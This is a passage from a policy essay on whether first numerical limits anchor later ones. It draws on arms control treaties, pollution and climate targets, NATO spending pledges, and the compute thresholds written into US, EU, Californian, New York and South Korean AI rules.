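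The blocs are more like the sellers who could agree, because both signed the treaty and have watched each other comply. So the failed laboratory tests are not a good reason to dismiss the concern that a loose cap could become a target.

### Strict and loose first limits

An initial limit seems to lead to stricter or looser demands depending on which side gains from it. The Zurich minimum was well above what most firms had been paying. Workers gained from it, got used to the gain and then asked for more. Plaintiffs lost nothing under the $1 million damage cap and had a large number to aim for.

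The blocs' cap of 100 looks more like the damage cap. B is happy with it, and A gains little that it could get used to. B may come to regard 100 as the amount it is allowed, which would make a later cut harder. A first cap of 60 would be more like the minimum wage, since A would gain something substantial and might treat 60 as the least it should accept next time. None of these experiments let the parties renegotiate the limit, so these comparisons are extrapolated from how they behaved under a limit set by someone else.

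A first limit can be weak because it is loose or because it is not enforced. Economists call a price ceiling nonbinding when it is so loose that it doesn't stop anyone from doing what they would have done anyway. The Zurich guideline set a demanding number that firms were free to ignore, yet it still raised what workers asked for and what firms paid. If A has to compromise on a first treaty, it might do better to accept weak enforcement of a cap of 60 than strict enforcement of a cap of 100. However, a cap that B openly ignores could lose its influence, and the experimenters did not test a guideline that had been in place for long.

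A loose limit can also change what the parties have by the time they negotiate again. Suppose B has only 60 units when the blocs adopt the cap of 100. The European deficit data give little reason to expect B to build more because of the cap, since governments inside the limit mostly did not move towards it. The cheaper petrol stations did move towards theirs, but they stood to profit from higher prices. B is in a similar position if it wants more units and has held back only because it feared how A would respond. B would then learn from the treaty that A will tolerate 100. If B builds up to that level, a later cap of 50 will require it to give up 50 units instead of the 10 it would have given up before the treaty.

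## What happened to first numbers in arms, pollution, climate and defence spending agreements

The history of treaties comes closest to the two blocs' situation, because governments that sign a treaty choose the limit themselves and may have to renegotiate it, unlike the workers and sellers in the studies of minimum wages and price ceilings. This history is harder to interpret than an experiment, because nobody can rerun a negotiation with a different first number.

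In a chapter of *Focal Points in Negotiation*, edited by Schuessler and van der Rijt (2019), the arms control scholar Mikhail Troitskiy looked for focal points in the history of arms treaties. He found traces of them but concluded that most numbers in the treaties are not focal points. Negotiators argue mainly about principles, such as whether two countries should have equal forces and what those forces are for. Once they agree on the principles, they usually settle the numbers fairly easily.

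One of Troitskiy's examples is New START, the 2010 treaty that limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Strategic weapons are those with the range to reach the other country's homeland. According to senior negotiators, the ceiling was not difficult to agree on, and neither side considered it a major concession. In arms talks generally, Troitskiy writes, numbers often cause less trouble than the rules for checking compliance.

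Weapons numbers are easy to work out because they follow from military plans. A government that wants to deter an attack by threatening a few cities needs only a small arsenal. One that plans to destroy the other side's missiles before launch needs more weapons whenever the other side builds more. As long as both governments plan to destroy each other's missiles, those plans limit how far a ceiling can fall, whatever influence the old number has on the negotiators.

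### Agreeing on a principle first

The choice of a focal principle can determine whether the old numbers affect the new limits. In the talks on conventional forces in Europe, the Soviet Union and its allies began with more weapons than NATO. Moscow wanted both sides to cut by the same percentage, while NATO wanted both to end up with the same number. Suppose one side has 300 tanks and the other 200. Cutting both by half leaves 150 and 100, so the larger side keeps an advantage. An equal ceiling of 100 removes that advantage, but the larger side must give up 200 tanks and the smaller side only 100.

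Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, accepted NATO's principle in 1988, and the parties signed a treaty two years later. He accepted it partly because it seemed fair, but also because, as Troitskiy explains, he already thought the Soviet forces in Eastern Europe were excessive and unaffordable.

A similar dispute arose over medium-range missiles, which the Soviet Union began deploying in Europe in the late 1970s. Moscow offered to freeze its missiles at the existing number if NATO deployed none in reply. NATO wanted to return to the situation before the Soviet deployments. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, although the Soviet Union had more to destroy.

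Troitskiy considers zero one of the most powerful focal points in arms control, but thinks it can be unstable when another principle competes with it or when a country could gain an advantage by hiding a few weapons. The zero limit on medium-range missiles lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile, which Russia denied. The two countries did not settle on a small number instead. By February 2026 American missiles of the banned range were close to deployment, according to a speech by Thomas DiNanno, the senior American arms control official, in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (DiNanno, 2026). A limit of "none" differs in kind from any other limit, and Schelling had warned that parties who break it may not find a new one in time.

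### Round numbers and precedents in diplomacy

In another chapter of the same book, Jonas Brown and I. William Zartman write that principles help at the start of talks, when the parties are deciding what kind of agreement they want, and that conspicuous numbers help near the end, when the parties are stuck on a detail and neither wants to be seen giving in.

The negotiators of the 1996 nuclear test ban had to decide how many of the executive council's 51 members must approve an inspection. The United States wanted a simple majority of 26, and China wanted two thirds, or 34. China later offered 31, and the treaty requires at least 30, the midpoint between 26 and 34. That number was an obvious place to stop, and Brown and Zartman found no general principle behind it.

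Settling at the midpoint can be a poor choice if the parties will negotiate again. If one party demands 0 and the other 100, they may split the difference at 50. But if the first party later returns to 0 and treats 50 as the other's opening position, splitting the difference again gives 25. Brown and Zartman see this risk in Morocco's offer of autonomy to Western Sahara, which was meant as a compromise between integration and independence. A commentator later proposed joint sovereignty, which split the difference between autonomy and independence. A party that expects this has a reason to refuse the first compromise, or to insist on a rule that justifies keeping the number.

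Even a small change to a well-known number is not necessarily a sign of anchoring. Schuessler notes that negotiators who answer to the public may want slightly more than the obvious result, so that they can show people at home how hard they fought. If the blocs moved their cap from 100 to 97, the three-unit cut might be meant mainly to impress A's voters.

A precedent can speed up an agreement when it offers a formula that the parties already know. In 1911 the countries that hunted fur seals in the North Pacific negotiated to protect the herds. Canada had already agreed to stop hunting at sea in return for a share of the seals that others took on land. The negotiators extended this arrangement to Japan and Russia, and the resulting system lasted into the 1980s. They reused the method of compensating those who gave something up, which could work with different quantities.

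A party that dislikes a precedent can look for a different one. Ecuador and Peru agreed on most of their border in 1942, and Ecuador lost about 5,000 square miles. Aerial photographs taken in 1946 suggested that the agreement was based on too low an estimate of the size of a river basin. Ecuador declared the agreement void in 1960 and later compared its position with other South American cases in which a country had rejected an arbitrator's decision. The photographs gave Ecuador an argument for reopening the border, though Ecuador also had an obvious interest in doing so.

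An old number can also lose its influence between negotiations because states stop following it. At a conference in 1958, the United States wanted to limit territorial seas to three miles, mainly so that its submarines could move freely. But in 1945 it had made a broad claim to the resources of its continental shelf, and Latin American countries cited this when they claimed much more of the sea. Arab states and the Soviet Union supported 12 miles. The conference failed to agree, and several countries then claimed 12-mile zones on their own. By the next conference in 1960, three miles was no longer a serious option, according to Brown and Zartman. A proposal for six miles of territorial sea and six more of fishing rights failed by one vote. States adopted a 12-mile limit in 1982.

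### Strategic arms from SALT to New START

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced the first ceilings on American and Soviet long-range missiles in 1972, when the two countries froze their launchers at roughly the numbers they had built or were building. The freeze allowed the Soviet Union about 1,600 land-based launchers and the United States 1,054. The United States was ahead in bombers and in missiles with several warheads, but many members of Congress objected to the lower American figure. The first limits led Congress to demand the principle of equality more than slightly better numbers, and it asked the president not to accept a future treaty with lower limits for the United States.

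At Vladivostok in 1974, President Gerald Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed to limit each side to 2,400 missile launchers and bombers. In March 1977 Jimmy Carter's new administration proposed lowering the limit to between 1,800 and 2,000. Soviet leaders rejected this within days and insisted on the Vladivostok figures as the basis for a treaty. The SALT II treaty of 1979 set an initial limit of 2,400, to be lowered by about 6% to 2,250 by the end of 1981.

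Among the arms ceilings, this is the clearest case of an earlier limit apparently anchoring a later one. But the Soviet Union had other reasons to refuse Carter's proposal, which would also have halved its force of very large missiles. The 2,250 ceiling was also close to what both countries already had. When they signed the treaty, the United States declared 2,283 launchers and bombers and the Soviet Union declared 2,504.

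In the 1980s the two countries started counting warheads as well, because many missiles now carried several and a limit on launchers was a poor guide to how many targets each side could destroy. At Geneva in 1985, Ronald Reagan and Gorbachev endorsed the principle of cutting their nuclear arms by half. At Reykjavik a year later they turned it into ceilings of 6,000 warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers, and both figures went into the START I treaty of 1991. Troitskiy describes this order, with the principle first and the numbers afterwards. The ceiling of 1,600 is exactly two thirds of the Vladivostok figure, but coincidences like this are easy to find once the result is known.

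Later ceilings on warheads were much stricter:

| Treaty | Warheads allowed on each side | Cut from the previous upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| START I (1991) | 6,000 | |
| START II (1993, never in force) | 3,000 to 3,500 | 42% |
| Moscow Treaty (2002) | 1,700 to 2,200 | 37% |
| New START (2010) | 1,550 | 30% |

These changes are larger than anchoring predicts. The Cold War had ended, and both governments wanted smaller and cheaper arsenals. The old numbers may still have had some effect in the last round. In 2009 the two presidents agreed to set the new ceiling between 1,500 and 1,675, and the top of that range is just below the Moscow Treaty's lower figure of 1,700. The percentages are approximate because the counting rules changed. New START counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry.

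In 2013 President Barack Obama said that the United States could cut its deployed strategic weapons by up to one third, which would have lowered the ceiling from 1,550 to about 1,033. Troitskiy thinks that Obama was aiming for 1,000, a round number that officials in both countries had already discussed. Some argued that a nuclear superpower should have at least as many warheads as all the smaller nuclear states combined, and others that it needed ten times as many as any one of them. Both arguments led to about 1,000. Obama's proposal therefore used the old ceiling as its baseline, but its target may have come from a different focal point. Russia did not endorse the goal, citing American plans for missile defence, and the ceiling stayed at 1,550.

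### What the parties have said since New START expired

New START ended on 5 February 2026. Its text allowed only one extension, which the two countries had already used in 2021. In September 2025, Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the main limits informally for another year. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that President Donald Trump first called this a "good idea", but that the United States never formally replied. On the day the treaty expired, Trump said he wanted a "new, improved, and modernized" treaty instead.

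DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament the next day that the treaty's limits on warheads and launchers were "no longer relevant". He objected to what the limit of 1,550 warheads left out, not to its size. The treaty had covered almost all deployed American nuclear weapons but only a fraction of Russia's, because Russia has thousands of shorter-range weapons and has developed new types that the treaty did not limit. It also did not cover China, which DiNanno expects to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. If he is right, the old arguments for a ceiling of 1,000 no longer work, because the smaller nuclear states together will have more warheads than that.

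Russia has kept using the old New START limits as its reference point. Its foreign ministry first said that it no longer considered itself bound by the treaty, but a week later Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov promised that Russia would respect the limits as long as the United States did not exceed them (The Moscow Times, 2026). In November, Russia and its allies were still expressing regret that the treaty's status quo had not survived, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (2026).

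Lavrov's promise shows how an expired number can still serve as a focal point. Each government knows what the limit was and what the other would take as a breach. As a precedent, both countries said they would keep observing the 1972 limits after these expired in 1977, but they were negotiating a replacement at the time. By December 2026 the United States was not negotiating with either Russia or China, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). The expired treaty's inspections have also ended, so it is harder for either side to be sure the other is keeping to 1,550.

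China will not accept the old treaty as a starting point for its own limits. Its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, replied to DiNanno that the United States and Russia should make cuts first, and urged the United States to respond positively to Putin's offer. The leaders of all three countries met in Shenzhen in November and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but their statement contained no steps towards limits. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that, according to Trump, China wants the United States to give up 2,000 weapons in return for stopping its build-up. That demand is based on the size of the American stockpile, not on the treaty's limit of 1,550.

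This history suggests that the two blocs' cap of 100 is vulnerable if a third bloc starts to build, or if B develops a weapon that the treaty doesn't count. A would then have more reason to reject the cap as the wrong measure than to haggle over whether it should be 90 or 50.

### The naval ratio of 1922

After the First World War, the main naval powers agreed in Washington to limit their battleships and other large warships. The United States and Britain could have 525,000 tons of battleships each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. Japan had asked for 70% of the American total and accepted 60%, partly because the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands.

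At the London conference of 1930, which extended the limits to smaller ships, Japan asked for 70% again rather than treating 60% as normal. It got 70% in light cruisers and destroyers and equality in submarines. The treaty gave it 60% in heavy cruisers, but the United States agreed to delay some of its building so that Japan would stay above that ratio for several years. The result was close to what Japan had asked for, yet many of its naval officers felt betrayed, and the treaty set off a political crisis in Tokyo.

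In 1934 Japan demanded parity with the United States and Britain. When they refused, it gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, whose limits lapsed at the end of 1936. Japan's demands had risen from 70% to parity over 12 years under an agreed limit. This resembles Bartling and Schmidt's experiment, in which sellers who had accepted a low price under competition asked for much more when they renegotiated.

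The ratio was only one of several causes of this. Japanese naval planners had treated 70% as the minimum for a successful defence since before the First World War, so the 1922 number did not create that demand. By 1934 Japan had also occupied Manchuria and left the League of Nations, and opponents of naval limits had gained power within its navy. The ratio seems to have given these opponents a conspicuous symbol of inferior status, because 5:5:3 makes the inequality more obvious than a list of permitted ships would. A focal principle can help negotiators agree and still give one side a reason to reject the whole arrangement later.

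### Sulphur and other air pollution

In the 1985 Helsinki Protocol, 21 countries agreed to cut their emissions of sulphur, the main cause of acid rain, by at least 30% from 1980 levels by 1993. The number was easy to understand and to defend in public, but it had little to do with the damage each country's emissions did to forests and lakes. Britain refused to sign, calling the figure arbitrary and objecting to the base year because its emissions had already fallen a good deal during the 1970s.

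By the early 1990s scientists had mapped Europe's critical loads, the amounts of pollution that its ecosystems can absorb without lasting damage. Computer models could estimate where each country's sulphur fell and what it would cost to prevent. The negotiators of a second protocol, signed in Oslo in 1994, used these maps and models instead of a uniform percentage cut. They aimed to close 60% of the gap between the sulphur that fell in 1980 and the critical loads, at the lowest total cost.

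The national targets that followed varied widely. Germany promised a cut of 83% by 2000 and Spain one of 35%. Britain, which had rejected 30%, promised 80%, though it had until 2010. Once the negotiators had agreed on a principle, most countries' targets were no longer anchored to the old figure of 30%. But the negotiators still used a round number, 60%, that no ecosystem required. The new protocol also kept 1980 as the base year.

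The 30% cut may not have been what made the second cut possible. The first protocol did keep governments meeting, reporting their emissions and paying for research. But the countries that signed it had together cut their emissions by more than half by 1993, well beyond the 30% they had promised. Many of them were switching to cleaner fuels and fitting filters to power stations for their own reasons, so the first limit may have required little that they would not have done anyway. Some of the later ambition probably reflects cuts they had already made.

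The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required industrialised countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which deplete the ozone layer, by the late 1990s. In 1990 the parties agreed to phase them out by 2000. The change from half to none fits Schelling's expectation that limits move between conspicuous points. By then, new evidence had linked CFCs to the Antarctic ozone hole, and manufacturers were developing substitutes. Rich countries also agreed to pay part of the poorer countries' costs. The parties divided the bill using the United Nations' existing scale for members' contributions, which Brown and Zartman call the obvious focal point. The parties therefore had good reasons to go to zero that were unrelated to their earlier agreement on 50%.

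### From 2°C to 1.5°C

The 2°C limit, the best-known number in climate policy, began as a passing remark by the economist William Nordhaus in the 1970s. He suggested keeping global temperatures within the range of natural variation, which he thought warming of more than 2 or 3°C would exceed. He admitted that his method was "deeply unsatisfactory", and his later cost-benefit calculations favoured a limit of about 3.5°C. Jaeger and Jaeger (2010), in *Three views of two degrees*, trace how the 2°C figure spread after he had stopped using it.

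An international advisory group revived the 2°C figure in 1990 as a limit beyond which the risk of grave damage would increase rapidly. In 1995 scientific advisers to the German government derived it differently. They took the highest global average temperature of the last several hundred thousand years, about 16.1°C, and added a margin of half a degree. That allowed a further rise of 1.3°C from the average at the time, 15.3°C. Adding the 0.7°C of warming since pre-industrial times gives 2°C. The half-degree margin was itself a round number, and a slightly different margin would have produced a less convenient total.

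The European Union adopted 2°C as its limit on global warming in 1996, and the G8 group of large economies endorsed it in 2009, shortly before the Copenhagen climate conference. Jaeger and Jaeger argue that neither the risk of catastrophe nor the balance of costs and benefits gives a reason to choose 2°C over nearby numbers. They see it as a focal point, like a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour. A town could choose 47 or 53, but drivers need one limit that everyone knows, and the town can change it after some experience. They also thought the target would still be useful if warming exceeded 2°C for a time, as a speed limit is when some drivers break it.

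They wrote that 2 was "a much better focal point than, say, 1.5", though they allowed that another number might replace it one day. Five years later, governments meeting in Paris agreed to keep warming "well below" 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. Small island states had campaigned for 1.5°C since before Copenhagen because they feared that rising seas would make their countries uninhabitable at 2°C. The Copenhagen text did not adopt their number, but it promised a review of the long-term goal that would consider 1.5°C, which gave them a fixed occasion to argue for it again.

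Focal-point theory did not predict this change well. The new number was less round than the old one, and two supporters of the theory had used it as their example of a weaker focal point. The campaign and new research on the risks made it prominent. Schelling expected that parties could make a number prominent beforehand in this way, but that makes it harder to predict which number will stand out.

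The Paris Agreement kept the old 2°C limit alongside the new 1.5°C one, so governments that thought 2°C too dangerous and governments that found 1.5°C unrealistic could each point to a number they accepted. According to a 2018 assessment by the United Nations climate panel, staying within 1.5°C would require carbon dioxide emissions to reach net zero around 2050, about 20 years earlier than for 2°C. An adjustment that looks small relative to the anchor can therefore require much more of the parties.

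A stricter goal is also not evidence that governments did more. Each country chooses its own emissions target under the Paris Agreement, and 2024 was the first calendar year in which the global average temperature was more than 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels.

### NATO's spending pledge

At their 2014 summit in Wales, NATO members pledged to move towards spending 2% of GDP on defence within a decade. Only three of the 28 members spent that much at the time. Schuessler and van der Rijt doubt that anyone had calculated that 2% was the best figure. Members might have thought 1% too little and 3% too expensive, but 1.97% would have worked as well as 2%, although nobody would have proposed it.

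A higher number is stricter in NATO's defence spending pledge, because it requires governments to spend more. At a 2025 summit in The Hague, members agreed to reach 5% of GDP by 2035. At least 3.5% is to go on defence as NATO had previously defined it, and up to 1.5% on related needs such as infrastructure and protection against cyberattacks. The target under the old definition therefore rose from 2% to 3.5%.

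NATO published each member's spending against the 2% pledge every year, and American presidents complained about members that fell short. Trump suggested doubling the target to 4% in 2018 and demanded 5% in 2025. Splitting the 5% into 3.5% and 1.5% gave Trump the figure he wanted, while other governments could count some spending that they would have needed anyway. The original 2% pledge was weak, since it carried no penalties and most members missed it in the early years, but it became a baseline for a much stricter target.

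But Russia had invaded Ukraine in 2022, and European governments were no longer sure that the United States would defend them. Many would have raised their spending without any pledge. The Hague declaration tied the 3.5% target to the forces that NATO's military plans required, so it had a better justification than the 2% target. Spain objected that it could provide its share of those forces for 2.1% of GDP. That figure is close to the old target, which might suggest anchoring, but Spain is also far from Russia and its government faced strong opposition to higher military spending.

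### Reading the cases together

| Subject | First number | Later number | Direction | Did negotiators argue from the old number? | What else had changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet launchers and bombers | 2,400 each (1974) | 2,250 (1979) | Slightly stricter | Yes, especially the Soviet side | A new US administration |
| US and Russian strategic warheads | 6,000 each (1991) | 1,550 (2010), no binding limit since 2026 | Stricter, then lapsed | Since the expiry, Russia does and the US does not | End of the Cold War, later China's build-up |
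| Japan's battleships | 60% of the US total (1922) | Japan demanded 100% (1934), and the limit lapsed | Looser | Yes, as a grievance | Japan's expansion and domestic politics |
| Sulphur emissions | 30% cut (1985) | Separate national cuts, such as 83% and 35% (1994) | Stricter for most | Mostly about ecosystems, but 1980 stayed the base year | Maps of damage, models, cleaner fuels |
| Global warming | 2°C (2009) | Well below 2°C, with efforts towards 1.5°C (2015) | Stricter | Yes, and the old number stayed in the text | Research on risks, the island states' campaign |
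| NATO defence spending | 2% of GDP (2014) | 3.5%, plus 1.5% for related needs (2025) | Stricter | Yes | War in Ukraine, US pressure |

Negotiators referred to the old number in most of these cases, but that does not show whether it changed the result. In three of them, the later agreement also measured something new. Strategic arms talks went from counting launchers to counting warheads, the second sulphur protocol used damage to ecosystems, and NATO added a category of spending. Orr and Guthrie's review suggests that an anchor has less influence when the later number measures a different kind of quantity, so changing the unit may help parties move away from an old number. It is equally possible that parties change the unit because they have already decided to move away from that number.

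The main difficulty is the lack of a comparison case. To know how the Vladivostok figure of 2,400 affected SALT II, we would need to see the same two governments negotiate in 1979 after agreeing on 2,000 in 1974, or on nothing. Caselli and Wingender could compare countries with and without the European Union's deficit rule, but hardly any treaty allows even that comparison. Britain's record on sulphur comes closest. Britain never accepted the 30% cut, yet in 1994 it promised 80%, the same as Sweden, which had accepted the earlier cut. This suggests that a country can accept a strong second limit without having signed a weak first one. However, Sweden promised to finish ten years earlier, and Britain was under pressure from neighbours that had signed the first protocol.

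People also tend to choose examples by their outcomes. A writer who believes that weak agreements lead to strong ones will think of CFCs, while one who believes the opposite can point to the Japanese navy. Agreements that nobody reopened have no second number to compare, so they are missing from a table like this one, even if the first number was the reason nobody tried. The conclusion also depends on the end date. In 2011, strategic arms control would have looked like a success for gradual tightening because each treaty was stricter than the last, but since February 2026 there has been no binding limit.

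A small change from the first number can have several explanations. Anchoring would explain the cut from 2,400 to 2,250, but so would loss aversion or a focal point at the old number. We would also expect it from two governments that each had about that many launchers and bombers and saw no advantage in having fewer. A large change also doesn't show that the first number had no effect. NATO might have gone straight to 4% in 2025 if members had not spent a decade thinking of 2% as the standard, or it might have stayed below 3% without a pledge to build on.

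Records made during the talks can narrow the possible explanations. If a government's private instructions set a target before its delegates discussed the old number, and the target then moved towards that number without any new information, anchoring becomes more plausible. If the instructions already named the final figure and gave military or economic reasons for it, interests are the better explanation. Public speeches are less useful, since a delegate may cite an old number only because it supports a position chosen for other reasons. The testimony about New START is valuable because the negotiators had little to gain from saying that their most famous number had been easy to agree on. But they were relying on memory, and people affected by an anchor often don't notice it.

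## What later AI laws did with the first compute thresholds

Lawmakers in several countries have written compute thresholds into AI rules since 2023. Those who came later knew the first numbers, so their choices provide some evidence of what happens to an initial limit in AI policy. This evidence is much weaker than an experiment would provide, because there are fewer than ten rules, the drafters could read each other's work, and most of the governments were making their own law without needing another government's consent.

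Nearly all the thresholds are powers of ten. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP is ten times as high as one of 10²⁵ FLOP, so it is looser.

### The sequence from 2023 to 2026

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the first compute threshold. It required developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to the government, along with the results of safety tests. No known model had used that much compute. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, published by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), 10²⁶ FLOP is about five times the compute used to train GPT-4. The threshold matched earlier proposals to set it just above the systems already in use. The order set a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, because such models may be dangerous with far less compute.

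The order's two thresholds applied only until the Secretary of Commerce defined the technical conditions for reporting, which the Secretary was then to update regularly. But when the department proposed a reporting rule in September 2024, it kept 10²⁶. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the rule was final. Earlier that month, the outgoing administration had issued the AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export controls that also used 10²⁶ to identify the models it covered (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). The Trump administration withdrew the framework in May.

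The European Union's negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, a few weeks after Biden's order, and chose a threshold of 10²⁵. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold poses a "systemic risk", and its provider must then test it, reduce the risks, secure it and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the number was meant to capture the most advanced models, which then cost tens of millions of euros to train. GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra were already above it. Biden's order had set its threshold above the existing models, so the two numbers followed from different principles.

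California's first attempt was Senate Bill 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024 with a threshold of 10²⁶. Legislators later added a condition that the compute had to cost more than $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, partly because a law aimed only at the largest models could overlook smaller ones that were just as dangerous. A year later he signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, which also has a threshold of 10²⁶. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* explains that SB 53 replaced the cost condition with a revenue test. Some duties apply to every developer above the threshold, and others only to those with revenues of more than $500 million.

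New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, between the two Californian decisions. It combined 10²⁶ operations with a compute cost of $100 million, the same thresholds as SB 1047. It also covered cheaper models made by distillation, which uses a larger model to train a smaller one. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it. The amendments kept 10²⁶ and adopted California's revenue test of $500 million.

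South Korea's AI law took effect in January 2026. A government decree under it applies extra safety duties to AI systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations if they also meet conditions on their technology and risks.

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Other test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order (October 2023) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for biological data | None | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (agreed December 2023) | 10²⁵ | None, but the Commission can add models below the threshold | In force |
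| California's SB 1047 (2024) | 10²⁶ | Compute cost above $100 million | Vetoed |
| US AI Diffusion Framework (January 2025) | 10²⁶ | Only models whose weights were not public | Withdrawn May 2025 |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed (June 2025) | 10²⁶ | Compute cost above $100 million | Amended |
| California's SB 53 (September 2025) | 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million for some duties | In force |
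| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million | Enacted |
| South Korea's decree (January 2026) | 10²⁶ | Conditions on technology and risk | In force |

Later AI laws reused the compute threshold from Biden's order but attached different obligations to it. Biden's order required developers to report to the government. The RAISE Act as first passed would have forbidden them to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53 has no such ban and relies mainly on published safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection.

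There is no agreed standard for counting training compute. Most public estimates include only the final pre-training run, in which a model learns from a very large dataset. The EU Act also counts fine-tuning and the compute used to generate synthetic training data, and SB 53 counts later modifications. The same model could therefore be above 10²⁶ under one law and below it under another.

This lets negotiators change a limit's effect without changing the number. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, asked the EU to stop counting compute used for synthetic data. That would have loosened the rule while keeping the threshold at 10²⁵.

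### Who can change the number

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends that any law with a threshold also give someone the power to update that threshold. It warns that definitions of earlier technologies have sometimes become useless or even counterproductive when regulators failed to update them. It also suggests reviewing the threshold on a fixed timetable. In a survey of US federal agencies, all said that periodic reviews had improved their rules at least some of the time, and agencies were more likely to carry out reviews when the law specified an interval.

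Legislators can easily drop the power to update a threshold while keeping the number, as Wiener's two California bills show. SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the threshold to reflect new technology, scientific research and accepted national and international standards. SB 53 kept the threshold at 10²⁶ but made it harder to replace, because the state's Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year and can only recommend changes to the legislature.

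South Korea's legislature left the compute threshold to a presidential decree, so the government can change it without passing a new law. The European Commission's *Article 51*, in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, provides that the Commission "shall" amend the EU threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. The Commission can raise or lower the threshold through a delegated act, a type of regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' Council objects.

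### Pressure to loosen the European threshold

Most of the pressure on the Commission has been to loosen the threshold. According to MLex, a regulatory news service, France asked for an urgent review in a document of 20 January 2025 and wanted a new number before the duties on model providers began that August. The industry position paper asked for 10²⁶ by the same date, arguing that 10²⁵ covered less capable models than lawmakers had intended. It did not explain why the threshold should be 10²⁶ rather than, say, 5 × 10²⁵.

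Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a looser threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that the Commission still had not committed to any change by April 2026.

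In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the EU's AI Act, simplifying and delaying some of its rules. The duties on general-purpose models stayed on their original timetable, as The National Law Review noted, and the consolidated text still has the 10²⁵ threshold. The Commission had said a year earlier that it preferred to keep the threshold separate from the simplification package, since it could change the threshold by itself. The unchanged number therefore does not necessarily show that legislators were attached to it.

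The old number is also the fallback. If the Commission does nothing, 10²⁵ stays, and France and Germany cannot adopt another number on their own, so the threshold can last even if nobody is anchored to it. The two countries are in the same position as bloc A when the treaty continues until both sides replace it, except that they want a looser limit.

The Act has other ways to deal with a poorly fitting threshold, which may make changing it seem less urgent. *Article 52* lets a provider argue that its model should not count as a systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ if it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

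A second European threshold changed much more easily. The Act also places lighter duties, such as publishing information about training data, on general-purpose models that pose no systemic risk, but it sets no compute threshold for what counts as general-purpose. In early 2025 the Commission suggested 10²² in a working paper for public consultation, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) describes. The final guidelines that July used 10²³. The Stack reported that by then Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, had found at least 201 models at that level and another 126 that might be.

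The Commission thus raised its proposed threshold of 10²² tenfold within a few months, but has left the enacted threshold of 10²⁵ unchanged for much longer. This fits the distinction between a first offer and an initial limit. The Commission could drop its proposal without anyone's consent, whereas companies and regulators had already based their plans on the enacted threshold. Still, this is only one case of each kind, and the two thresholds trigger very different duties.

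### How a fixed threshold changes its meaning

A compute threshold can become stricter or looser without anyone changing it. Developers use more compute every year, so more of their models exceed any fixed threshold. They also learn to use compute more efficiently, so a model with a given capability needs less of it and can fall below the threshold.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates that the largest training runs grow 4.6-fold each year. The LawAI article cites research finding that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. Both rates come from past trends and could change, but they are good enough for an example.

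Suppose a government set a threshold of 10²⁶ in October 2023, when the largest training run had used 2.1 × 10²⁵, which is Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. The threshold was then nearly five times the largest run. After three years of growth at 4.6 times a year, the largest run is about 97 times bigger:

2.1 × 10²⁵ × 4.6³ ≈ 2.0 × 10²⁷.

This is 20 times the threshold. The rule covered no developers in 2023, but it now applies to the leading ones and to others well behind them.

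Now take a capability that needed exactly 10²⁶ in October 2023. Three years is four periods of nine months, so the compute needed falls by half four times:

10²⁶ ÷ 2⁴ = 6.25 × 10²⁴.

A developer could now build a model with that capability and stay below both the American and European thresholds. So although the fixed number now covers more models, the models that fall below it can also be more capable than before.

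A government that wanted to restore the threshold's original meaning would have to choose between raising it to about 10²⁸, to keep it nearly five times above the largest training run, and lowering it to about 6 × 10²⁴, to cover the same capability. The higher figure is more than 1,500 times the lower one.

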